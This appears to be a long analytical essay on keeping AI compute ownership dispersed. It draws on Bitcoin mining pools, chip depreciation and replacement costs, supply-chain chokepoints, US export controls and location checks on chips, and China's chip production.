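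These figures may understate the concentration. b10c found that several small pools send their members nearly the same blocks as AntPool, and suspects that they pass on AntPool's work under their own names. If every pool on b10c's 2025 list was still doing this in June 2026, AntPool's group would have had about 31%, and a majority together with Foundry. A miner who left AntPool for one of these pools might still have been working for AntPool. *Binance Pool Exit Sharpens Bitcoin Mining Concentration Concerns* (Brooks, 2026) reports that Binance's pool was due to close in November. That pool is on b10c's list, so its closure may have changed less than it seemed to.

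Governments have also moved mining from place to place. Chinese pools dominated the industry for more than a decade, according to Fortune (2026). When China banned mining in mid-2021, so many miners left that the world's mining power plunged, but the network kept running. Bitcoinist's *Bitcoin Hash Still Concentrated As Top 3 Nations Control 65%* (2026) reported that by April 2026 the United States had 37% of mining power, Russia had 17%, and China still had 12% despite the ban. So a powerful state could drive out most of the mining on its territory, but it couldn't stop Bitcoin, because owners could ship their machines to countries that let them in.

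### Giving the choice of payments back to miners

BitFury could move its machines because a pool operator doesn't own the hardware. The pool's members usually do, and they can switch pools by changing a setting. While they stay, though, the operator decides which payments go into the blocks, which is the part of operational control that matters for censorship. If a government told Foundry and AntPool to leave out payments to a dissident, most of the owners would help enforce the order without having chosen to.

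Newer protocols separate the two jobs. Under DATUM and a feature of Stratum V2 called job declaration, each miner can build its own block, and the pool only checks the work and shares out the income. A government that wanted to censor payments would then have to go to the miners one by one. OCEAN, a pool where miners can do this, grew from under 1% of blocks in April 2025 to 2.9% in June 2026. For most miners, choosing which payments to include is extra work for no extra pay, and the benefit goes mainly to other people.

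### When most of the mining power didn't get its way

For years Bitcoin's supporters argued about how to fit more payments into the record. Some wanted bigger blocks. Others preferred SegWit, which uses the space in a block better by changing how it stores the signatures on payments. In May 2017, 58 companies and other signatories made the New York Agreement to do both, according to Brave New Coin's *Segwit2x, ‘The New York Agreement’*. They planned to activate SegWit first and double the block size about three months later.

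Only about 30% of mining power had supported SegWit before the New York Agreement, according to a message from Mike Belshe, a leader of the Segwit2x project, preserved in *Segwit2x Final Steps* (Carvalho, 2017). By June, over 80% was signalling support for the agreement, according to *Bitcoin Miners Are Signaling Support for the New York Agreement* (Bitcoin Magazine, 2017). Some users had also announced that from 1 August their computers would reject blocks from miners who didn't support SegWit. SegWit took effect in August. The miners may have given in to the users' threat, or they may have accepted SegWit in return for bigger blocks. CryptoCoinsNews called the agreement's role in the outcome debatable.

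The bigger blocks were never introduced, although Fortune (2017) reported that in October more than 85% of miners still said they would adopt them. On 8 November Belshe and other leaders of the project called off the change, saying that they hadn't built enough consensus and that going ahead might divide the community. The Next Web's *Bitcoin community suspends controversial Segwit2X hard fork* (2017) gave the growing backlash as the main reason.

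Users had power because the coins are worth only what people will pay for them. Users who kept the old software would have rejected the bigger blocks, which would have split Bitcoin into two currencies. Exchanges, where people buy and sell coins, could then have listed the two separately and decided which to call Bitcoin. Suppose 85% of the mining power had moved to the new currency, but new coins sold for $1,000 and old ones for $5,000. The puzzle would at first have been equally hard for both currencies, so a machine would have won as many coins mining either one, and its owner would have earned 80% less mining the new one.

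The miners could have hurt the users too. With only 15% of the computing power left, the old network would have added a block every 67 minutes. The network makes the puzzle easier only once every 2,016 blocks, so the delays could have lasted about three months. This would have resembled a strike by hardware owners. Nobody knows who would have given in, because the leaders cancelled the change before then.

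The dispute is therefore weaker evidence against the power of hardware than it first appears, because miners gave up nothing by signalling, and pool operators signalled on behalf of owners who may have disagreed. Counting holders can also mislead, since holders in the same business with similar interests may agree even when ownership is dispersed. In May 2017 the pools were less concentrated than at any other time b10c studied, yet within weeks over 80% of mining power was backing the same deal.

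### What carries over to AI

A company that sells AI services depends on its customers much as Bitcoin miners depend on Bitcoin's users. If customers refuse to use a new model, the chips running it earn nothing. But a government that uses AI to watch its citizens doesn't need them to accept the results, so they can't overrule it the way Bitcoin's users overruled the miners. A ruler also has more reason to seize AI chips, which can do many kinds of work, than mining machines, which can only mine.

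AI probably favours large owners more than Bitcoin mining does. In the earlier comparison, a large provider's cost of running a model was about a twentieth of the cooperative's. In Arnosti and Weinberg's model, a cost advantage that big would give the provider at least 95% of the market if the cooperative took part at all. The model doesn't fit AI closely, since AI companies don't compete for a fixed prize. But the fixed prize discourages large miners from expanding, because each machine they add lowers the earnings of the machines they already have, whereas an AI developer can use extra chips to win new customers or build a better model.

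Miners weakened GHash by leaving it, and owners of AI chips may be able to do the same to an operator that runs inference. An owner whose chips run open models for one network could switch to another that runs the same models. Leaving would be harder during training, because the organiser would keep the unfinished model. Owners also need to know when to leave. Anyone could see GHash growing because Bitcoin's blocks are public, but nobody keeps a public register of who uses the world's AI chips. A mining pool can also accept strangers, because any computer can check a winning guess almost instantly. Strangers' work is harder to check in AI networks, which gives more power to whoever decides which machines may join.

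Some miners are now leaving mining for AI. They can't reuse their chips, but they have sites already connected to the electricity grid, which AI companies badly need. On 1 December 2026 the mining company Hut 8 announced an 18-year, $7.2 billion lease with an unnamed developer of frontier models, according to The Block's *Hut 8 signs 18-year, $7.2 billion data center lease* (2026). The lease covers about 200 megawatts and should bring in an average of $400 million a year after the site's running costs, or $2 million per megawatt. Hut 8 first has to build the data centre, but rent under a long contract is steadier than mining income, which rises and falls with the price of Bitcoin, according to IBTimes Australia's *Hut 8 Shares Jump*.

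American Bitcoin, a mining company majority-owned by Hut 8, keeps its machines at Hut 8's sites. It has 45 days to remove machines that together use about 200 megawatts, unless the two companies agree on an extension, according to Coin Insider's *Hut 8 Signs $7.2 Billion AI Data Center Lease*. Hut 8 will pay up to about $460 million to end the arrangements at four sites. American Bitcoin still owns the machines but must find another place to run them.

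Hut 8 is giving up control as well. The tenant can renew the lease twice, for ten years each, so it could stay until about 2065. Hut 8 has a say over what the tenant runs there only if the lease includes one.

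## Why dispersed ownership must be bought again every few years

If Hut 8's tenant stays until 2065 and replaces its chips every five or six years, it will go through about seven sets. People who want compute to stay spread among many owners will also have to keep paying for new chips, for three reasons. A few chips break. The rest earn less as newer chips do more work per dollar and per watt, and they make up a shrinking share of the world's stock even if they run perfectly.

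### Chips rarely break

On Delta, an American research cluster, the operators replaced only six chips, or 0.36% a year for A100s (the generation before the H100) and 0.82% for H100s. The H100 rate is rough, since it works out to two chips in five months. At that rate, the cooperative with eight H100s would have about a 28% chance of losing any of them in five years. People often quote a much higher failure rate of about 9% a year. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) traces that figure to Meta's training of its Llama 3 model, when 16,384 H100s had 419 unplanned stoppages in 54 days, 148 caused by faulty chips and 72 by the chips' memory. Meta was counting interruptions rather than replacements, and a restart fixes most memory errors.

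Google Cloud shut down its last P100 chips nine years after their launch, and Microsoft retired its V100s after eight, although both still worked. Software support can also end while chips still work. In August 2025 Nvidia dropped the V100's generation from CUDA, the software that programs use to run on its chips.

### When a working chip stops paying

An owner has a reason to keep a chip running as long as it earns more than its hosting and electricity cost. Epoch AI says AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. If rents fell at the same pace, an H100 that rents for $1.70 an hour now would rent for $1.31 next year. In less than five years, the rent would no longer cover hosting and electricity, which were $0.50 an hour in the earlier cooperative example.

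An owner who still has to recover the purchase price needs more than that. Fortune (2026) quotes Brightman, a critic of the hyperscalers' accounting, who counts a chip as obsolete once its revenue no longer covers the purchase price, the running costs and the cost of capital. He thinks this happens much sooner than the five or six years the companies assume.

Companies spread a chip's cost over its expected life. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, gives the example of a $40,000 chip, which costs $10,000 a year over four years and $5,000 over eight. The longer life raises reported profits without changing anything real. Most large owners have lengthened the lives they assume for servers and network equipment, according to Accounting Today, *The Useful Life Question*, Behind the Balance Sheet and Hudson Labs:

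| Company | Year of change | Expected life |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 2022 | From four years to six |
| Alphabet (Google) | 2023 | From four years to six |
| Oracle | 2023 | From four years to five |
| Amazon | 2024 | From five years to six |
| Amazon | 2025 | Back to five for some equipment |
| Meta | 2025 | From four or five years to 5.5 |

Alphabet's change cut its 2023 depreciation expense by $3.9 billion. Amazon reversed its own change because technology was developing faster, particularly in AI, according to the filing quoted in Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*. Amazon also retired some equipment early, which added $920 million to its depreciation in one quarter (Calcbench, *On Amazon and Server Lifespans*, 2025).

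Michael Burry, the investor who predicted the 2008 housing collapse, estimates that the big technology companies will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. The research firm Alpine Macro replied that such fears are overstated, partly because of software improvements, according to Fortune (2025). Rajgopal thinks both sides claim too much. The accounts could be wrong even if old chips still work, and a company may replace its chips quickly even if the old ones still have value.

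Recent resale prices support the longer estimates of how long chips stay useful. Multiplayer.it's *Le GPU non perdono valore* cites figures from Silicon Data showing that used A100s and H100s sell for far more than a three- or five-year depreciation schedule implies, and that the newer B200 sells for 158% of its original price. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, says the cycle people thought lasted four years is probably eight years or more. Huang has an interest in saying this because Nvidia sells the chips, but the resale figures don't come from him. However, resale prices depend on the chip shortage, and Rajgopal warns that they can change sharply because few used AI chips are sold.

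### How a share shrinks while every chip works

A chip can hold its price and still become a negligible part of the world's compute. If a group owns a share *s* of the stock, a fraction *r* of its capacity survives the year, and the whole stock grows by a factor *G*, then without new purchases

next year's share = s × r ÷ G

The table starts from a 10% share and assumes no chip ever breaks. Its first three rows use Epoch AI's growth rates for the stock in 2025, the stock in the year to mid-2026, and the capacity to run AI agents over that same year. The last row is a hypothetical case of much slower growth.

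| Yearly growth | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3% | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| 2.6-fold | 3.8% | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| 4.6-fold | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 1.3-fold | 7.7% | 5.9% | 4.6% |

Chip failures hardly affect the group's share. If 1% of its chips failed in the first year, its share at 2.6-fold growth would still be 3.8%. Even if it scrapped a fifth of them, its share would be 3.1%.

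Quarterly sales of compute grew about sixfold in 2023, during the boom that followed ChatGPT, but growth has since slowed to 2.5-fold a year. If sales keep growing at that rate, the total stock of compute will eventually grow at the same rate. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

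A ruler can therefore weaken dispersed owners without seizing anything. He can cut off their money, or pressure the few companies that could sell them new chips, and wait three years. Land reformers could keep ownership spread out more easily because a country's land doesn't triple every year, so a family that kept its field also kept its share of the total.

### The price of standing still

To keep a tenth of the stock of AI compute, a group has to buy about a tenth of what everyone buys. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend roughly $725 billion in 2026, by Tom's Hardware's count. A tenth of that is about $72 billion a year, or more than $210 for every American. The total includes buildings, which outlast chips, but excludes all other buyers. The consultancy Gartner expects nearly $1 trillion of spending on AI infrastructure in 2026 and another $6 trillion from 2027 to 2030,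 according to InfoCom's *Η Gartner προειδοποιεί για χάσμα μεταξύ επενδύσεων και εσόδων στις υποδομές AI* (2026). A tenth of that would cost nearly $100 billion in 2026 and an average of $150 billion a year over the following four years.

Existing public schemes are tiny by comparison. The American scheme NAIRR had compute equal to about 5,000 H100s in 2025, which would have cost $170 million at the H100's launch price. Continuing to own a tenth of the world's stock of AI compute would cost more than 400 times that every year. The fund Sanders proposes could afford this if it did pay out $350 billion a year, but each American's payment would fall from about $1,030 to about $820.

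The cooperative of 400 members would struggle too. At 2.6-fold annual growth, it would need to add the equivalent of 12.8 H100s in the first year to keep its tiny share. If chips have become 30% more cost-effective every year since 2022, an H100-equivalent now costs about $12,000, though the cooperative would probably pay more in the current shortage. At $12,000 each, the bill would be about $154,000, or $384 per member. In the earlier example, renting out all eight chips brought in only $175 per member. The next year's bill would be twice as high, because the cooperative would need 2.6 times as much new compute while the price per unit would fall only by a factor of 1.3.

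Huang's figures suggest that revenue from chips could cover the cost of replacing them. He says a gigawatt of AI capacity costs about $50 billion and brings in about $40 billion a year. Gartner calculates that data-centre owners need $8.5 trillion in revenue by 2030 to cover their spending, their financing costs and a 12% return, but it expects AI revenue of $3.6 trillion at most. A group that earned a tenth of that revenue would have $360 billion to put towards about $700 billion of purchases, before paying for electricity. It would probably earn less than half of that $360 billion, because Gartner expects most AI revenue to go to companies that own little infrastructure. Both Huang and Gartner could turn out to be right, because Huang is describing a shortage and Gartner is forecasting several years ahead.

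Medium-sized owners may be the first to struggle to replace their chips. Gartner predicts that more than 80% of specialist AI cloud companies will stop operating independently by 2030, because most won't earn back their investment before the current generation of chips is replaced. The hyperscalers can fund their AI spending for years from their other businesses. If Gartner is right, ownership will become more concentrated even if no government or rival intends it.

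### Who would keep paying

One remedy is an endowment, a fund that buys new chips with its investment income. At a 5% return, $1.45 trillion would cover a constant chip bill of $72.5 billion a year. If the bill grew by about 70% a year, as hyperscalers' spending has, the money would run out in the sixth year. Such growth probably can't last that long, but any endowment runs out eventually if its costs keep growing faster than its investments. The trustees could buy shares in AI companies, which might rise along with the cost of chips, but the trustees would then have a financial interest in the companies that the dispersed owners are supposed to check. A government that wanted to end the scheme could also tax or seize one fund instead of having to find thousands of machines.

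A levy paid in chips would adjust to growth automatically. Suppose the law made every large buyer hand over a tenth of its new chips to citizens' groups. If the total stock grew 2.6-fold a year, groups that started with nothing would have 6.2% of it after one year and 8.5% after two. This is the best of the remedies for starting dispersal, because a fast-growing stock is soon made up mostly of new chips. But if a new government suspended the levy after those two years, the same growth would cut the groups' share to 3.3% in one year and 1.3% in two, even if they kept every chip. The companies would have a strong reason to lobby for a suspension, because under the levy they would have to buy ten chips for every nine they kept.

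Citizens could avoid buying chips altogether if they had a legal claim on output, such as a right to a tenth of the hours that every data centre runs each year, whatever chips it uses. Their share would never shrink, but like Altman's slices, it would give them no control over the machines, and they would have to go to court if the companies stopped honouring it.

Under each scheme, the lasting power belongs to whoever can stop the payments: the trustees or a government that can raid their fund, the legislature that sets the levy, or the companies and courts that honour the claim. Dispersed hardware would still help, because the groups' chips would remain a significant part of the stock for a year or two after a levy ended, and the groups could use that time to fight for the levy's return.

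Buildings need replacing less often than chips. In October 2026 Microsoft raised the expected life of its offices and data centres from 15 years to 25, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft увеличила срок службы ЦОД до 25 лет*, although the Uptime Institute found that data centres last 11.3 years on average. A cooperative that owned a building and its grid connection could keep custody through several generations of chips paid for by its tenants. Like Hut 8, though, it would need a lease that gave it a say over what the tenants ran.

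### When old chips are enough

All this assumes that people need to keep their share, and many don't. Eight H100s that can run Kimi K2.6 today will run it just as well in 2030, and a better open model of the same size may have come out by then. In *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next*, Feeley (2026) points out that once a chip has paid for itself, its owner pays only the running costs, while someone who rents keeps paying for the provider's hardware and profit. He quotes Mark Zuckerberg saying in October 2026 that even an H100 was worth more than it had been a year earlier. Feeley also compares chips to canals and railways, which kept producing for decades after their first investors lost money. That comparison is less convincing, since Brightman notes that companies depreciated rail tracks over 40 to 45 years.

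How much old chips matter economically depends on whether compute stays scarce. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, a September preprint, models an economy in which automation makes some goods very cheap while others, such as land, stay scarce. Owning compute helps people get the scarce goods only if it earns a rent, meaning income that owners receive because there isn't enough compute to go round. After people have paid for the automated goods, the weight of compute ownership is

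(1 − share of spending on the scarce good) × compute rent ÷ total purchasing power

Song compares two cases. In the first, people want a fixed amount of the automated good and better technology lets the same chips produce it more easily, so the rent falls from 64 to almost zero. In the second, the chips limit how much people can have however good the technology gets, and the rent rises from 446 to 607. With total purchasing power of 1,000 and half of spending on the scarce good, the weight in the second case is ½ × 607 ÷ 1,000, or about 0.3. Someone with a tenth of the compute would get about 3% of the scarce good from owning it in the second case and almost nothing in the first.

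The numbers are invented. Song discloses that AI tools helped extensively with the algebra, code and drafting, and that the proofs still need a final human check. But the basic distinction is sound, and the world currently looks more like the second case. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a May 2026 finding that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. If Gartner is right about revenue, that may not last.

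Song adds that ownership might bring political influence even when it earns no rent, which the model leaves out. This seems right for someone who wants to run a model that nobody can take away. It seems less plausible for a compute strike, which works best in a shortage, when rents are high and strikers would pay the most to replace their chips.

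## How a few chip suppliers limit who can own compute

Owners who have to replace their chips every few years need suppliers willing to sell to them. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes nearly all AI chips. TSMC depends on machines made by a single company in the Netherlands, and three firms make most of the fast memory in the chips. Since 2022 the United States has used its influence over these suppliers to limit which foreign buyers can get the best chips.

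### From the lithography machine to the data centre

Nvidia designs Blackwell chips, but TSMC makes them. If Nvidia ships one in mid-December, Epoch AI's rough timings imply that TSMC printed its two logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, in late August. TSMC would then have mounted them in mid-October beside eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds them data.

Epoch AI also describes who can supply each stage:

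| Stage | Supplier | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns | ASML | All |
| Leading-edge fabrication | TSMC | About 90% |
| Packaging that joins logic to memory | TSMC | Nearly all AI chips |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Most of it between them |
| Design | Nvidia | Over 66% of AI compute in use at the end of 2025 |

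Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei designed most of the other AI chips.

An EUV machine prints chip features smaller than a virus. China wants its own, but Epoch AI thinks it probably won't have one until after 2030. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has to use older machines and print fine patterns in several passes, which is slower and more error-prone. SMIC's best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the process TSMC will use for Nvidia's Rubin chips fits about 224 million.

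A company with the right machines still has to learn to use them well, because a tiny flaw can ruin a whole die. If flaws fall at random,

share of good dies = e^(−flaws per mm² × area in mm²)

A new plant with one flaw per 1,000 mm² would lose about half of its dies if each measured 665 mm², but only about a third at 400 mm². Huawei's 910C chip and its successor, the 950, have dies of roughly these sizes, and Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably shrank the dies to lose fewer of them. An experienced manufacturer with a tenth as many flaws would lose only 6% of the larger dies.

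Memory makers have a similar problem because they stack dies. If each die in a stack of eight has a 95% chance of working, about a third of the stacks fail.

Chip design is the easiest stage to enter, as Google and Amazon have shown, but a new chip also needs good software. The Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips but couldn't complete a training run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and it went back to Nvidia's chips.

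### Who gets chips in a shortage

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging were scarcer than logic dies in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used about 12% of the world's advanced logic production that year, but more than 90% of the HBM and of CoWoS, TSMC's packaging process. TSMC expanded CoWoS nearly fivefold in two years, to between 65,000 and 75,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025. Memory may now limit supply more than packaging does. Even Nvidia, which gets more HBM than anyone else, is reducing the memory in next year's flagship chip because of cost and short supply.

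Memory makers and packagers have to build expensive plants before they can sell more, so they have good reason to favour customers who commit early. Suppose large buyers want 100 units of memory and small buyers want 25, but only 100 units are available. If suppliers cut every order equally, each buyer would get 80% of its order. But if the large buyers have already paid for 95 units, the small buyers get 5, a fifth of what they asked for.

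Prepaying also costs small buyers more. The 400-member cooperative needed about $154,000 of new chips to keep its share of the world's compute for a year. Paying a year early would cost it $23,100 in interest at 15%, compared with $9,240 for a borrower paying 6%. A chipmaker also might not bother to negotiate over such a small order.

In a shortage, a supplier also loses little by refusing a customer. After the United States tightened its export rules in November 2026, the bank Jefferies forecast that Nvidia could lose $44 billion to $62 billion of data-centre revenue the next year. According to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said total revenue wouldn't fall because so many other customers were waiting. Kress had an obvious reason to reassure investors, but her argument is plausible as long as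 the backlog lasts.

More memory is coming, and Epoch AI projects that Nvidia's yearly output will grow about fourfold between 2026 and 2028, to nearly 100 million H100-equivalents. But small buyers will benefit only if supply grows faster than large buyers' orders. If the shortage lasted until 2030 and the cooperative could buy only a fifth of the chips it needed each year, its share of the world's compute would roughly halve every year, falling to about a fifteenth of its starting level after four years.

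### How the United States has used its position

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export office of the US Commerce Department, began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China. A year later it extended the restrictions to weaker chips and required licences for sales to many more countries, so that buyers there couldn't pass the chips on to China (Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*). In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and more chipmaking equipment.

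BIS can restrict foreign-made products that have never entered the United States. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that American rules can cover a foreign machine because it contains an American-designed chip, and that since December 2024 BIS has presumed that all chipmaking equipment contains one. Suppliers in the Netherlands and South Korea are therefore less independent of American control than their location suggests.

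In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers and would have extended licensing to much of the world. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026.

Trump also loosened the limits on China. In December 2025 he said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, and BIS set the conditions in January. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists them. The sales were not allowed to reduce the production capacity available to American customers, and China and Macau could receive at most half as many chips as Nvidia shipped to customers in the United States. The chips also had to pass through the United States, where the government charged a 25% tariff.

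By May about ten Chinese companies had US permission to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but none had received any, according to Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026). China was now holding up the sales because it wanted its companies to use Chinese chips. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter ending in October, but around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them and didn't explain why.

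An H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100, so the chips in Hong Kong had about two-thirds of the computing power that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. Even companies as large as Alibaba and Tencent needed approval from two governments to use them. A cooperative in either company's position would have had far less influence.

### When old chips need new permission

On 16 November 2026 BIS issued a rule aimed at Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries. Exporters now need a licence if they know that chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives such companies more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). It also applies to companies from Russia, Iran and other countries on a US list.

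The rule also covers chips that have already arrived. If a data centre in Brazil starts renting its chips to a Chinese developer next year and goes over the limit, it needs American permission, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). BIS adds up the capacity of data centres that share work, so a network outside the United States that linked about 94 servers like the cooperative's could reach the limit if it let one Chinese company use them all.

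BIS may not have the legal authority for this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to say its rules didn't cover renting out computing power, and that it had supported a bill to give it that authority, which Congress hasn't passed. But data centres that already serve these companies have 90 days to get a licence or face limits on future exports. An owner who expects to need new chips may obey even if the order is legally weak, so the threat of export limits can give BIS control over how existing chips are used.

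The rule also makes it harder to spread ownership in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Shipments of advanced chips to these countries now need a licence, but a company headquartered in the United States can receive the chips there without one if its supplier reports the shipments every month. An American hyperscaler can therefore expand in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian university or cooperative can.

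These limits apply to exports, so for now American owners only have to wait in the queue for chips. The US government could still put its own orders first if it kept its priority powers under the Defense Production Act.

### Checking where the chips are

A licence does little good if the buyer smuggles the chips into China. The Chip Security Act would require a way to check that exported chips are where they should be, such as inspections, company statements or signals from the chips themselves.

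Such a signal can work by timing. Data travels about 200 kilometres through fibre in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends a chip a request and gets the reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26 milliseconds. Slow networks can make a chip in Singapore look too far away, but a smuggler can't make the signal travel faster. The chip also has to prove its identity with a secret key, or a different chip in Singapore could reply in its place.

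The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the location checks the bill would require "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could do them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that Nvidia has since said it will require certain foreign cloud companies to use its own location checks. Nvidia would be unlikely to do that if such checks were infeasible.

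In November the Senate's annual defence bill included the Chip Security Act and two related measures. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more say over chip exports, and the Match Act would press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. Support grew after Jensen Huang left Nvidia that month in a scandal over alleged Chinese spying, which Beijing denies. On 3 December Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reported that Congress was still considering the bills. The head of an advocacy group put the chance of at least a couple of the measures passing at up to 65%.

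Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that a version of the bill gives officials up to a year to require location checks and doesn't say that inspections must be unannounced. These objections are fair if the goal is to stop smuggling. But people who own chips as protection against a government may worry more that the checks will work, because machines scattered among thousands of homes are hard to seize partly because they are hard to find. Chips that regularly report their location would make those machines much easier to find.

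### How far China has got with its own chips

China has put more effort than any other country into ending its dependence on these suppliers. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to make 1.5 million of them in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. But those chips amount to only about 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of the 23 million Epoch AI expects from Nvidia.

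Many of these chips also depend on foreign parts. A teardown of Huawei's 910C found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Before the United States restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in December 2024, Chinese companies had stockpiled more than 10 million stacks, enough for one to two million of Huawei's chips. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of that year's chips will use Chinese HBM, while 750,000 will use slower memory. If Huawei could use only Chinese HBM, its output might stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028.

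Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to count and measure the cooling equipment on the buildings of one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling capacity shows roughly how much power the chips can draw. Four buildings could supply 286 megawatts, and three of them seemed to be running. Combining this with estimates of Huawei's sales, they calculated that about 113,000 Huawei chips were operating there, equivalent to about 81,000 H100s.

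That is only 7% of the compute at SpaceX's Colossus 2. The method is imprecise, and the likely range is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. Even the top of that range would be about an eighth of Colossus 2's compute. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach 141,000 early in 2028.

Huawei's chips do better at running models, where memory speed often matters more than arithmetic. Epoch AI guesses that Huawei's new 950DT will cost about $20,000, half the price of Nvidia's B300. At those prices, Nvidia's chip does 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, but the two chips offer the same memory speed per dollar. DeepSeek plans to run its models on at least 160,000 950DTs, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. That is about half as many as Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. People who mainly want to run open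 models might be content with such chips if they could get them.

### Whether owners could get round a refusal

A chip buyer needs every stage of the supply chain to work, so a refusal at any one stage can leave it without chips. The suppliers have some power over one another, since ASML could hurt TSMC and TSMC could hurt Nvidia. This may well discourage them from cutting each other off, but it does little to protect the buyer at the end of the chain. Suppose a chip passes through four companies and each independently has a 10% chance of refusing to help a particular buyer. The buyer gets the chip 66% of the time. If each stage had two independent suppliers, the figure would be 96%, because the buyer could turn to the second when the first refused. Having the stages in different countries doesn't give the buyer this alternative, and it lets more governments block the sale.

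Allied governments restrain the US government to some extent. Congress would have little need for the Match Act if the Netherlands and Japan already did everything it wanted. But a cooperative couldn't count on the Dutch government to support it in a dispute over eight chips.

A cut-off doesn't stop the chips people already have. An owner who is refused a shipment can keep running the same models, and China's stockpile of memory kept Huawei's production growing for about two years after export controls began. During that time, owners could look for other suppliers or fight the decision in court. But their share of the world's compute keeps shrinking while they wait, so they become more willing to give in to a supplier's threats as their chips age. Owners could buy spare chips in advance, but those would also fall behind newer ones.

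High profits have also attracted new suppliers. Google's own chips now compete with Nvidia's, and Peddie's *AI chip scarcity reshapes infrastructure strategy* describes a wider move towards custom chips as companies struggle to get enough. These chips could help a buyer whom Nvidia refused, but they mostly need the same factories and memory as Nvidia's, so their designers often compete for the same scarce capacity. American export rules can cover them too.

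Only China is building something close to a separate chip supply chain, and American export controls gave it a strong reason to. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman says he voted for strict export controls on satellites in 1998. Foreign companies responded by designing satellites without American parts and advertising the fact. He sees the same thing happening with Huawei, which shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

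So far Huawei has few AI chips to sell outside China. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* reports that Eric Xu, one of the company's chairmen, said it couldn't even meet Chinese demand and sent only limited quantities abroad. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, Huawei would make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, more than half of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2026. A country that the United States refused to supply could then turn to China, which would have its own conditions.

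## What national compute programmes change

Almost every Western democracy has adopted policies since 2022 to depend less on foreign compute, according to *AI Compute Sovereignty* by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu. Governments usually say they want sovereign compute, meaning AI computing capacity under a state's own jurisdiction and control. Such capacity may keep a foreign government or company from cutting off a country's access. But it won't necessarily protect citizens from their own government, and it may give that government more power over them.

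### Why estimates of national shares differ

In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated from customs records that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for all other countries.

An older estimate, still widely used, comes from *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), which gave the United States about 75%, China 15% and the European Union 5%. The American and Chinese figures came from Epoch AI's May 2025 snapshot of large computing clusters. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, the dataset covered only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputing performance in March 2025. China's share may therefore look smaller now because the data have improved rather than because China has fallen behind.

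The estimates also measure different things, which matters most for China:

| What the estimate measures | China's share |
|---|---|
| Cloud regions with AI chips | 17% |
| Computing power of known large clusters, May 2025 | 15% |
| Electricity that the chips use | About 11% |
| Computing power that has ended up in China since 2022 | About 10% |
| Computing power that Chinese companies own | About 5% |

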